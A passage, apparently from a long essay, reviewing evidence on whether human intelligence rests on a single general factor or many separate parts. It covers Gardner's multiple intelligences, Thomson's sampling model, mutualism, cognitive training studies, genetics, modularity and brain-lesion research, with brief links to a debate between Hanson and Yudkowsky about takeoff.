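- People can express it in symbols, as they do with words or musical notation.
- Psychometric tests support it.
- Laboratory experiments can separate it from other abilities.
- It has an identifiable core process for handling information.

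Choosing abilities by criteria like these takes a good deal of judgement. Davis and colleagues report an objection from one critic, White, that a psychologist with a different background would have chosen different criteria and so found different intelligences. They accept that Gardner's training influenced the theory, but argue that the criteria are better because he drew on so many disciplines. That is a reasonable defence of his breadth, but it doesn't justify settling on eight intelligences rather than five or thirty.

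Gardner claims that every healthy person has all eight intelligences, in a mixture unique to that person, and that a talent for one doesn't necessarily come with a comparable talent for another. Both claims are compatible with a general factor. If two abilities correlate 0.5 and scores on both follow the usual bell curve, only about a third of the people in the top tenth for one will be in the top tenth for the other. Most of us know a brilliant mathematician who is hopeless with people, but there would be plenty of them even if the two abilities were closely related.

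The dispute therefore depends on the stronger claim that the intelligences are largely independent of each other. Gardner and his colleague Walters once wrote that a significant correlation between the intelligences, on appropriate measures, would disprove their independence.

### What direct tests found

Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the theory with 200 people in *Beyond g*, published in 2006. They gave each person two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. Most of the intelligences had at least one test that didn't depend on words.

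Scores on all the purely cognitive tests correlated with general ability. The tests also correlated with each other and produced a large general factor. The tests that loaded most highly on this factor were a test of mathematical reasoning and a classification task that Visser had included to measure naturalist intelligence. If naturalist intelligence were a separate faculty, that task should have been one of the poorer measures of what the tests had in common.

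Gardner's theory fit the results better outside the purely cognitive tests. Musical ability, bodily-kinesthetic ability and one of the two intrapersonal measures showed no significant correlation with general ability. A study of 200 people can't reliably distinguish a correlation below about 0.14 from zero, so it might have missed a weak connection. But music, at least, seems much less related to intellectual ability here than in the school Spearman studied, where it correlated between 0.51 and 0.63 with every academic subject. This may be because a school's ranking of musical talent depends more on diligence and instruction than a short test does.

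Gardner replied that Visser's tests relied too heavily on linguistic and logical intelligence, so their scores would have correlated whatever else they measured. Visser and her colleagues answered that correlations come from differences in how well people do a task. If everyone fully understands a test's instructions, the need to understand them can't create differences in scores, so it can't produce correlations. They also asked Gardner which tests he would accept. Waterhouse (2023) recounts the exchange in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*.

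Gardner and Moran want "intelligence-fair" assessments, which would measure bodily intelligence through movement, for example, and interpersonal intelligence through real social situations. In the 1980s Gardner and his colleagues developed such assessments for preschoolers and found distinctive profiles in children as young as three or four. Both sides expect distinctive profiles, however, so this finding doesn't favor either one. Gardner later chose not to be directly involved in testing, partly because he feared that schools would use the results to label children.

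Gardner and Moran also argue that correlations between tests might reflect the intelligences working together. That is possible, but it makes the theory much harder to test. If low correlations count as evidence that the intelligences are separate and high ones as evidence that they interact, no set of scores could contradict the theory.

Other studies have had mixed results. One that Waterhouse reviews found separate linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial scores. Another gave 294 children both a conventional set of ability tests and tasks based on Gardner's theory. The Gardner-based tasks shared one factor and the conventional tests shared another, with no general factor covering both. This is hard to reconcile with Gardner's theory, which implies that his intelligences should not share a single factor, but it doesn't fit a simple version of g either. Researchers devised their own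 measures for each study, so it's hard to tell whether they disagree about how human abilities are organized or only about how to test them.

Robert Sternberg, another American psychologist, proposed only three intelligences: analytic, which ordinary tests measure; creative, which is needed for new ideas; and practical, which is needed for everyday problems. In 2003 Nathan Brody reanalysed results from Sternberg's own test and found that the three scores correlated with each other and with a standard measure of general ability. These results gave little reason to think that the three abilities were independent, though Sternberg's wish to test more than analytic skill is still reasonable.

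### Where psychologists agree

Most psychologists who study test scores accept something close to Carroll's hierarchy. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), which marked a hundred years since Spearman's paper, described a wide consensus that g is at the top and added that narrower abilities improve long-term predictions about people's lives. Even Davis and colleagues acknowledged that g was the predominant view in academic psychology. Waterhouse concluded in 2023 that nobody had shown a clear division of cognition into separate intelligences.

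Psychologists still disagree about how to divide the middle of the hierarchy, and about whether g corresponds to one thing or only summarises the joint effect of many. In 2026 Gardner wrote that new evidence continued to support his basic claims, and his example came from patients with brain damage, not from test scores.

*The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence* (Gardner, 2026) describes work by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues with two people who had severe aphasia. Brain damage had left them unable to produce or understand ordinary language. The researchers gave them puzzles without words, such as choosing the pattern that completed a grid or working out the rule that changed one set of digits into another. Gardner reports that people with aphasia can succeed at logical tasks like these.

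### Differences between people and parts of a mind

Vocabulary tests and pattern puzzles both have high loadings on g, so healthy adults who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Yet an injury can apparently destroy most of a person's language and leave much of their ability to solve such puzzles. These findings are compatible because the correlation describes how people differ, while the injury shows which parts of one mind can work without the others.

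A correlation across people can even run opposite to the relationship within one person. Across a group of typists, the fastest tend to make the fewest mistakes, because they have had the most practice. But any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes, so using the group correlation to predict the effect of typing faster would give the wrong answer.

Factor analysis also can't detect anything that everyone has to the same degree. Calculating a correlation starts with subtracting the average score from each person's, which removes whatever they all share. Suppose every healthy brain had an identical module for recognising that objects continue to exist when out of sight. People would fail many tasks without it, but it wouldn't load on any factor because it wouldn't cause any differences between their scores. Visser and her colleagues used the same reasoning against Gardner when they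 said that an ability everyone has mastered can't make tests correlate.

Because g describes differences between people, it gives limited support to either side of the takeoff debate. Yudkowsky argued that all healthy people share the same complex mental machinery. If he was right, that machinery is what test scores reveal least, however many parts it has. Hanson can't use the number of narrower abilities in Carroll's hierarchy as a count of modules either, because those abilities also describe differences between people. In 1904, Spearman carefully attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left the question of which it was to later research.

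## Could many independent parts produce a general factor?

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, thought a group of functions could explain Spearman's correlations as well as a single function could. He illustrated this with dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916). Each die represented one independent influence on a schoolboy's marks, and a test score was the total shown by a particular set of dice.

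Thomson used 145 dice for ten tests. 109 of the dice counted towards one test only, and the other 36 counted towards several tests but never more than five. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and treated the totals as exam marks.

The tests correlated because they had dice in common. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in both, so the expected correlation between them was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. By Spearman's criterion, a figure close to 1 indicated a general factor, and Thomson's dice averaged 1.04. Thomson also calculated the correlations for ten tests that did share a core of 19 dice. On average, they differed by only 0.016 from the correlations he expected without a shared core. An investigator would need more than a thousand pupils to tell the two arrangements apart.

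Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand, and he admitted they weren't random. One such arrangement was enough to show that Spearman's criterion could give the wrong answer. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. In later versions each test drew its parts at random, which made the mathematics much simpler.

### The sampling model

Suppose a mind has N independent parts, and each part varies in quality from person to person by the same amount. A test uses a random selection of the parts, and a person's score is the sum of their qualities. If test 1 uses a share p₁ of the parts and test 2 uses a share p₂, their correlation follows in three steps:

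- Test 1 uses p₁N parts. The variances of independent parts add up, so if each part has a variance of 1, the scores on test 1 have a variance of p₁N. Scores on test 2 have a variance of p₂N.
- Each part in test 1 has a chance p₂ of also being in test 2, so on average the tests share p₁p₂N parts. This is also their covariance, because only shared parts make the two scores move together.
- A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances.

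r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂

A single general factor with loadings of √p would produce exactly the same pattern. A psychologist who ran a factor analysis on the scores would find a substantial g, even though nothing in the model corresponds to it.

If a mind had 1,000 parts and each of ten tests used a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 parts, so every correlation would be about 0.5. The first principal component, the weighted total of the ten scores that captures the most variation, would explain (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 percent, of the variation, which is within the usual range for real tests. Yet only about one of the 1,000 parts would be used in all ten tests, since the chance of that for any given part is 0.5^10.

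The statistician Cosma Shalizi tried a less tidy version in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He gave 1,000 simulated people 2,766 independent abilities and added these up in different combinations to make 11 tests. One factor described 47.8 percent of the variation. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new combinations, the average was 29 percent.

Hanson relied on the same idea in 2014, when he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a g factor would appear "even with independent module variation", because most tasks use many modules. Under the formula, this holds only if different tasks share a large fraction of their modules. If each test used a random 5 percent of them, the correlations would be about 0.05, far below what psychologists find. So either a typical module helps with a great many tasks, or a few modules that nearly every task needs account for most of the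 correlation.

The number of parts, N, cancels out of the formula, so a mind with a dozen parts and a mind with a million can produce the same correlations. But improving one part would affect them very differently. In the example with 1,000 parts, improving one part by one standard deviation (the typical amount by which people differ on it) raises scores by 1/√500, or about 0.045 standard deviations, on the half of the tests that use it, and doesn't change the rest. If a single cause produced the same correlations, improving it by one standard deviation would raise scores on every test by √0.5, or about 0.71 standard deviations.

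### Is this just g in pieces?

In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson's model assumes the general ability it claims to do without. Any test can draw on any part, so each part is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has replaced one g with thousands of little ones. This is partly right, because the random version of the model needs parts that are useful for many kinds of problem, though in Thomson's original dice experiment no part helped with more than half the tests. But even if a psychologist can treat one g and a thousand little ones as much the same thing, someone trying to improve the system would have a thousand things to improve instead of one.

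In 2006, van der Maas and his colleagues listed more specific difficulties that earlier critics had raised. Sampling implies that complicated tests, which use more parts, should have the highest loadings on g, but some very narrow tests have high loadings too. Tests that seem unrelated sometimes correlate strongly, while tests as similar as repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. If tests sampled from a common pool, brain damage should also cause more general harm than it sometimes does.

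Shalizi himself pointed out another problem, that one factor explained all the correlations in his simulations, while explaining the correlations among real intelligence tests takes several. Thomson's model can produce verbal and spatial clusters if verbal tests tend to draw on one region of the pool and spatial tests on another. This is a reasonable repair, but it makes the model easier to fit to whatever psychologists find.

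Tredoux also objects that adding up parts is a poor description of solving a problem, because hard problems have steps that depend on each other and something has to coordinate them. In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway addressed part of this objection with their process overlap theory. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) classes it as a new version of sampling, in which some processes serve particular kinds of task and others serve nearly all tasks. The widely used ones are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions.

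In process overlap theory, strength in one process can't fully make up for weakness in another. Suppose solving a verbal puzzle requires knowing the words and keeping track of a rule, and someone has a 90 percent chance of the first and a 50 percent chance of the second. If the two are independent, the chance of solving the puzzle is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. Perfect vocabulary would raise it only to 50 percent, but a 90 percent chance of keeping track of the rule would raise it to 81 percent. Executive processes, such as keeping track of a rule, limit performance on many different tests, so they make the scores correlate. This would also explain why fluid ability is so close to g, since unfamiliar problems depend heavily on executive processes.

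Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory treats g as a summary of test performance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes a choice between treating g as a cause of performance and treating it as a consequence. Process overlap theory has several executive processes and no single general ability, but those few processes have far more influence than any of Thomson's parts.

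### Abilities that help each other grow

The parts of a mind might also become correlated as it develops, without any overlap between tests. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, suggested that abilities help each other grow, and called this mutualism. They compared a mind to a lake. Clean water helps plants and plants help animals, so biologists who measured all three in several lakes might well find that some lakes did better on everything. They wouldn't need a hidden general quality in each lake to explain this.

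In the model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The sum runs over every other ability j. Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help from other abilities, which depends on factors such as the size of the brain systems behind it. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. For instance, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn make better use of short-term memory.

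Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. For two abilities that help each other equally, this means x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁, and the solution is:

x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂)/(1 − M²) and x₂ = (K₂ + MK₁)/(1 − M²)

Each ability's final level depends on both limits. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and have equal variance, the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is proportional to 2M and their variances are proportional to 1 + M², so their correlation is 2M/(1 + M²). When M is 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, although the two abilities started out uncorrelated.

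With more abilities, much weaker help is enough. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities and set every M to 0.05. The correlations came out close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. When the researchers made the help stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, they got four group factors with a general factor above, much like Carroll's hierarchy. The correlations stayed positive even when about a fifth of the influences were harmful.

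Two people can have the same high g in this model for different reasons. One might have an exceptional capacity for memory and the other for language, and each strength gradually improves their other abilities. The model also explains why tests of very young children predict adult scores poorly. The correlations take time to develop, and a child's early ability levels don't affect the levels they eventually reach.

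Mutualism spreads improvements more widely than sampling does. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising one ability's limit by 10 points would eventually raise that ability by 11.4 points and each of the other 15 by 1.9. The total gain is 40 points, four times the original improvement. If every M were above 1/15, or about 0.067, the abilities would grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues regard this as unrealistic for people and keep M below that threshold. Mathematically, though, strong feedback among many parts can produce runaway growth without a general factor, a possibility that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky put at the centre of the argument.

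### Can test scores tell these theories apart?

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) updated Thomson's sampling model and concluded that it can't be distinguished statistically from Spearman's single-cause model, so psychologists can't choose between them by comparing how well they fit the data. *Measuring mental capacity*, by Bartholomew, Deary and another colleague, repeated the point and added that the two models give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Van der Maas and colleagues found that some versions of mutualism are also equivalent to factor models, including the version in which all abilities help each other equally.

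In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi has since suggested, as an idea for someone to try, examining the shape that people's scores form rather than the correlations between tests. If a few factors produce the scores on many tests, then without random noise the scores should lie on a line, a plane or another flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors. Thomson's model has no such restriction if it has more parts than tests. Finding scores off the line would not rule out Spearman's own theory, however, because the specific ability behind each test would also spread them off it.

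Changing one ability and seeing what happens to the others is a more direct method. It's also the most relevant to takeoff, because it tests how improving one ability affects the others, and the theories differ on that.

| Theory | What would raise many abilities at once | Expected effect of training one skill |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Raising g | Little elsewhere, unless the training raises g |
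| Thomson's sampling | Improving many separate parts | Small gains on tests that use the same parts |
| Process overlap | Improving an executive process | Wide gains from executive training, narrow gains from other training |
| Mutualism | Improving any ability and waiting | Gains that gradually spread |

### Does improving one ability lift the others?

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is an obvious thing to train because it correlates strongly with reasoning. In one common exercise, the n-back, people watch a series of items and respond whenever one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 studies of n-back training and found that it raised scores on tests of fluid ability by 0.24 standard deviations, or 3 to 4 IQ points.

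A less encouraging 2016 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working-memory training, all with a control group and tests before and after. People who trained got better at other working-memory tasks. But compared with control groups that also did some kind of activity, they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic. Studies with larger gains in working memory didn't have larger gains in other abilities.

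The type of control group matters because people who do nothing between two tests may try less hard on the second, or expect less of themselves. That makes the larger review more persuasive about distant abilities. Its results fit sampling fairly well, since a few weeks of practice might improve only a small number of parts. They are harder to explain with process overlap theory, unless people learned tricks for the exercises without improving the executive processes themselves. They are also compatible with a single g if the training never raised it. Mutualism can partly account for them too, because its effects take time and most of the studies were short.

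School lasts much longer. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people in 2018 and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. The size depended on how researchers had separated the effect of schooling from the tendency of brighter children to stay on longer:

- Studies that compared people with similar earlier scores but different amounts of schooling found about 1.2 points a year.
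- Studies of laws that made pupils stay at school longer found about 2.1 points.
- Studies of children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school found about 5.2 points.

An IQ score averages several tests, so it can rise because g has risen or because some particular skills have. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tried to find out which of these schooling improves, using data from 1,091 people in Scotland who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at about 70. The statistical model that best fitted the data, after allowing for scores at 11, linked schooling directly to some of the skills and not to g.

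This is some of the best evidence for separable parts, because school is about the largest deliberate attempt to improve minds. It also counts against strong mutualism, at least in adults, since gains from school had more than fifty years to spread to other abilities. But the evidence comes from one group of people in one region, their schooling wasn't randomly assigned, and a single test at age 11 can't fully measure what they were like beforehand.

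Studies of development give mutualism more support. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested teenagers and young adults twice on vocabulary and reasoning. People who began with better vocabulary improved more at reasoning, and vice versa. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, so each starting score accounted for only 2 to 4 percent of the variation in improvement at the other skill.

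Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. They also showed by simulation that such data could have favoured the rival theories if those had been right. Neither study tested whether changing people's vocabulary changes their reasoning, so a third influence, such as having many books at home, might explain some of the connection.

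*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes a single strong g as something that helps a person who has more of it perform better, with the benefit carrying over to different tasks. That is a bolder prediction than any of these studies tested. To test it properly, researchers would have to find something that raises g and check whether scores rise in proportion to each test's g loading. Neither working-memory training nor, in the Scottish data, schooling seems to have produced this pattern, so either human g is very hard to change or there is no single thing to change.

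### What the genes add

Genes are another place to look for a single powerful cause. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the DNA and test scores of 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence, implicating 1,016 genes. Each had a very small effect. A score that combined variants from across the genome predicted at most 5.2 percent of the differences in intelligence in new groups of people.

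Many genes can affect one thing, so these genes don't by themselves support Hanson's thousands of modules. Thousands of variants influence height, for example, which is a single quantity. Nor does g running in families show that it is one thing. Shalizi points out that if Thomson's independent parts are each partly heritable, their total will be too, and so will any g calculated from it.

A more informative question is whether the same variants affect different tests. Javier de la Fuente and colleagues examined this in 2021 with seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 percent of the genetic differences in scores, ranging from 9 percent for one test to 95 percent for another. Many variants therefore have broad effects. They could be acting on a single mechanism that all the tests need, on many parts that different tests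 share, or on one ability that then helps the others grow. The genetic studies haven't found any common variant that makes a large difference by itself.

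## Is the brain a set of special-purpose parts or one learning system?

Test scores and genes can't show how much separate machinery lies behind human abilities. Brain injuries give more direct evidence, because they destroy part of that machinery and doctors can see which abilities remain. Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, and experiments on young animals show how an area develops when it receives unusual signals.

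People who argue about this evidence often use the word "module", which the philosopher Jerry Fodor popularized in 1983. He meant something stricter than a part that an engineer could change on its own.

### Fodor's modules

Fodor thought perception and language depend on modules but thinking doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features he attributed to modules. They work quickly and automatically, and each handles a narrow kind of information with its own brain circuits. They develop on much the same schedule in every child and fail in characteristic ways after an injury. To count as a module, a system had to have most of the nine features to a considerable degree.

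Fodor cared most about a feature called informational encapsulation, which means that a module can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. His standard example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. The lines still look unequal even after you have measured them and are certain that they are equal.

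Fodor argued that people can't decide what to believe using only one small store of information, because any fact might turn out to bear on any other. Babylonian records of eclipses, for example, have helped astronomers work out how much the earth's rotation has slowed. People also judge an idea partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe. So Fodor expected the mind to have many separate input systems and a general-purpose centre. He doubted that scientists would ever understand the centre well, since they couldn't study it a piece at a time.

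Even perception may be less sealed off than Fodor thought. When people see one flash and hear two beeps, they report seeing two flashes. The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion also varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are almost immune to it. A defender can reply that experience shapes the module in childhood and that it works by itself from then on. This is reasonable, but it means that learning plays a large part in producing the illusion, which is Fodor's own best example.

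### Modules for reasoning too

Evolutionary psychologists took the idea much further. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, and that specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones. They expected natural selection to have produced a mind like a Swiss Army knife. The French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber named this view massive modularity, and called it "an extremist thesis" in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001).

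The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote the fullest defence of massive modularity in 2006. He dropped the requirement that modules be encapsulated, and has described the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular". Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, widened the term further to cover any mechanism specialised for a function. Because Fodor used a narrower definition, he could disagree with Barrett and Kurzban about whether reasoning uses modules even if they agreed about all the experiments.

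Carruthers argues, much as Simon does with his watchmakers, that evolution needs parts it can alter one at a time. But some traits don't change alone. The number of lungs an animal has depends on the same developmental mechanisms that make its left and right sides match, and brain areas tend to grow together. This makes it hard to infer from evolution alone that the brain is made of many small parts.

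The philosopher Richard Samuels questioned whether specialised problems imply specialised machinery. He suggested that a few general devices with a library of specialised programs could do just as well, as a phone does with its apps. There is also little direct evidence of separate modules for reasoning. The best-known candidate is a mechanism for social exchange, which would help people notice when someone takes a benefit without giving what they owe in return. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have trouble with this kind of reasoning also have other social difficulties, so nobody has shown that the mechanism can fail by itself.

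The positive manifold is also hard to explain under massive modularity. If each kind of reasoning had its own machinery, it is unclear why people who are good at one kind would tend to be good at the others. Defenders can answer that modules share components, which is close to Thomson's sampling model. But the more components the modules share, the less an engineer could improve each module separately.

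### What an injury can separate

Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but can still recognise objects. Faces may have machinery of their own, or they may just be harder to recognise, because they all have the same layout and differ only in detail. If they are just harder, mild damage to a single recognition system would affect faces first.

A man whom researchers call C.K. had the opposite problem. After a car hit him, he could no longer recognise everyday objects by sight, but he recognised faces as well as anyone. In experiments that Morris Moscovitch and two colleagues described in 1997, he was shown paintings of faces composed of fruit and vegetables, and he could see the faces but not the fruit and vegetables. If one system recognised both faces and objects, and faces were simply harder, C.K. should have had at least as much trouble with faces as with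 objects.

Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation, meaning that one injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, while another injury does the reverse. It is good evidence that each ability needs something the other doesn't. The two abilities may still share most of their machinery, as C.K. needed his eyes for both.

A double dissociation also can't show where the separate parts came from. In 1995 David Plaut published simulations of a neural network that had learned to read words through a single learning procedure. When he damaged one set of connections, the network did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, while severe damage elsewhere made it do worse on concrete words. The network had come to rely on different connections to different degrees for the two kinds of words, though nobody had designed a module for abstract words.

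### Language and reasoning

Many philosophers have thought that language makes complex thought possible. According to MIT News' *What is language for*, this was almost impossible to test until researchers had tools to measure when the brain's language machinery was active. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews the evidence from these tools and argues that language and thought are doubly dissociated, meaning that either can be impaired while the other stays intact.

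In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with injuries confined to limited areas of the brain. They compared damage to the language network with damage to the multiple-demand network, a set of areas that become active during many kinds of difficult task. The two networks lie side by side in the frontal lobes, and their positions vary slightly from person to person, so knowing that an injury is frontal doesn't reveal which network it has affected.

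The researchers dealt with this by scanning healthy volunteers. They located the language network by having 220 people read sentences and lists of made-up words, and the multiple-demand network by having 63 people remember positions in a grid. If 40 percent of the volunteers showed language activity in some spot, a cubic centimetre of damage there counted as 0.4 cubic centimetres of damage to the language network.

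The researchers also had to estimate how much fluid intelligence each patient had lost, since few patients would have taken an intelligence test shortly before their stroke. They used a reading test to estimate each patient's earlier ability, because the knowledge it measures usually survives an injury. From this estimate and the patient's age, they predicted scores on two sets of puzzles and compared them with the patient's actual scores.

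| | Correlation with damage to the multiple-demand network | Correlation with damage to the language network |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Verbal fluency | 0.17 | −0.28 |

A negative correlation means people with more damage did worse. In the verbal fluency test, patients listed as many words beginning with F, A or S as they could, and the researchers removed the part of the score that fluid intelligence predicted. Of the four correlations, only the two negative ones are statistically significant.

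The pattern is clear, but the effects are small. Based on the squared correlations, damage to the relevant network accounted for 9 percent of the variation in lost fluid intelligence and 8 percent of the variation in fluency. The team also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, so the results don't cover the worst damage to language. Studies of people with severe aphasia, such as the two Gardner discussed, are a better test of that, and they also point to preserved reasoning.

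Exact arithmetic may be an exception. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) links problems with exact numbers to damage in the left frontal and temporal lobes. That link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the severity of each person's aphasia. The study found no such dependence on language for rough estimates of quantity. So people may need words, or something very close to them, to add 17 and 26, but not to see which of two crowds is larger.

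*Brain function in language and associated networks* (2026) raises a more general objection, based on autistic children who speak very little or not at all. Some have normal scores on nonverbal IQ tests, but their understanding of meaning doesn't reach normal levels, even on tests designed for them. The researchers think this is the closest thing to a human mind without language. The evidence is imperfect because autism affects much besides speech. But adults with aphasia had decades of language before their injury, so studying them can't rule out that children need language to develop some kinds of thinking. Woolgar and colleagues limited their conclusion to mature brains.

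### A general-purpose network

The multiple-demand network is the best candidate for a general system in the adult brain. The British neuroscientist John Duncan named it that because tasks with very different content all activate it. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026) places its main areas in the frontal and parietal lobes and in the folds beneath them, and describes it as a leading candidate for the system that coordinates the brain's other systems.

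Duncan thinks the network divides a problem into steps and assembles what each step needs. In the corresponding areas of a monkey's brain, the same neurons can represent different information as the task changes, according to *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012). People with major frontal injuries sometimes lack this kind of control, and can explain a rule correctly but then fail to follow it.

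Woolgar and colleagues had first studied their 80 patients in 2010. Earlier researchers had mostly compared people with frontal injuries to people with injuries further back, and got no clear result. The 2010 study looked instead at the areas that are active during fluid intelligence tests. Damage to those areas in either the frontal or the parietal lobe predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and damage elsewhere didn't.

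Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, calculated the general factor, g, from a range of tests taken by 241 patients and looked for places where brain damage was associated with a low g score. These places formed a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including the long fibres that connect distant areas. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, noted in a Caltech announcement that g might have depended on the whole brain instead. The team suggested that g draws on connections between the regions that handle words, space, working memory and control. Barbey, Colom and colleagues, in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, also linked g to a distributed network in a study of 182 patients.

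This fits Yudkowsky's "major systems" fairly well, but later studies disagree about where the system is. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on 12 problems from Raven's matrices. Only patients with frontal injuries did worse than the healthy group, especially if the injury was on the right. Damage to the multiple-demand network made no difference.

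This is less of a contradiction than it looks. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage to the network, leaving only 23 for comparison. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the share of each injury that fell inside the network, while Woolgar and colleagues measured the amount of damage to the network. A 2-cubic-centimetre injury entirely inside the network would score 100 percent on Cipolotti's measure. A 40-cubic-centimetre injury that was half inside would score 50 percent, although it destroyed ten times as much of the network.

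The results also depend on which test is used. In an earlier, smaller study by the same group, right frontal lobe injuries impaired performance on Raven's matrices, a test of visual patterns, while left frontal lobe injuries impaired performance on a verbal reasoning test. "Fluid intelligence" may therefore depend on somewhat different areas for pictures and for words.

Different kinds of reasoning can still share an area. In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) tested 247 patients on two new tasks. In one, patients had to find sets of numbers that followed the same abstract rule, such as growing steadily larger or darker. In the other, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. For example, if Ann is taller than Beth and Ann is taller than Carol, it doesn't follow that Beth is taller than Carol. Both tasks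 and Raven's matrices depended on a right frontal network, which counts against a separate module for each type of reasoning.

Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, found signs of both general and specialised machinery in 473 patients. They mapped the damage associated with poor language, memory, spatial ability and speed, first with g included and then with g removed. The maps overlapped less with g removed, and some abilities had a clearly separate location only then. The damage associated with low g was mostly in the left hemisphere, around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes and in the fibres beneath it. This differs from Cipolotti's right frontal area, perhaps because Sozer's team used many verbal tests.

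The multiple-demand network doesn't account for everything that people with frontal brain damage lose, either. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* describes studies of patients with frontal damage or disease. Once researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, the patients no longer did worse on a well-known card-sorting test, but they still had trouble juggling several tasks at once. The adult brain seems to have at least one system that many abilities depend on, but improving that system wouldn't improve every ability.

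### The case for a common learning rule

An adult brain's specialised areas might all have come from the same kind of learning. In 1978 the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, does much the same thing everywhere. He had noticed that its regions look similar under a microscope, with the same layers and narrow columns of connected cells. On his view, the visual cortex handles vision mainly because the eyes send signals to it. Two years later, A. J. Rockel and his colleagues reported that a narrow strip through the depth of the cortex contained about 110 neurons almost everywhere they looked, in animals from mice to humans. The exception was the main visual area in primates, which had more than twice as many.

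If Mountcastle was right, an area that receives the wrong input should learn to use it. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested this in newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature. They destroyed the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eyes and cut off the auditory pathway's input from the ears. The fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory pathway instead, and the auditory cortex began to respond to light and developed a map of the visual field. Many of its cells responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do.

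In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the ferrets could see with their rewired auditory cortex. They used animals with only one rewired hemisphere and trained them to go to one side for a light and to the other for a sound. During training, the lights appeared where the normal hemisphere could detect them. When the researchers then showed a light that only the rewired hemisphere could detect, the ferrets went to the side for lights. So they seemed to experience the light as sight, even though its signals reached their auditory cortex.

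The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart, but they needed wider stripes than normal ferrets do. The map of line angles in their auditory cortex was less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex. The experiment shows that auditory cortex can learn to do some of the work of visual cortex. But the tasks were fairly simple, and both areas normally process signals from the senses, so it doesn't show that any area can learn any job equally well.

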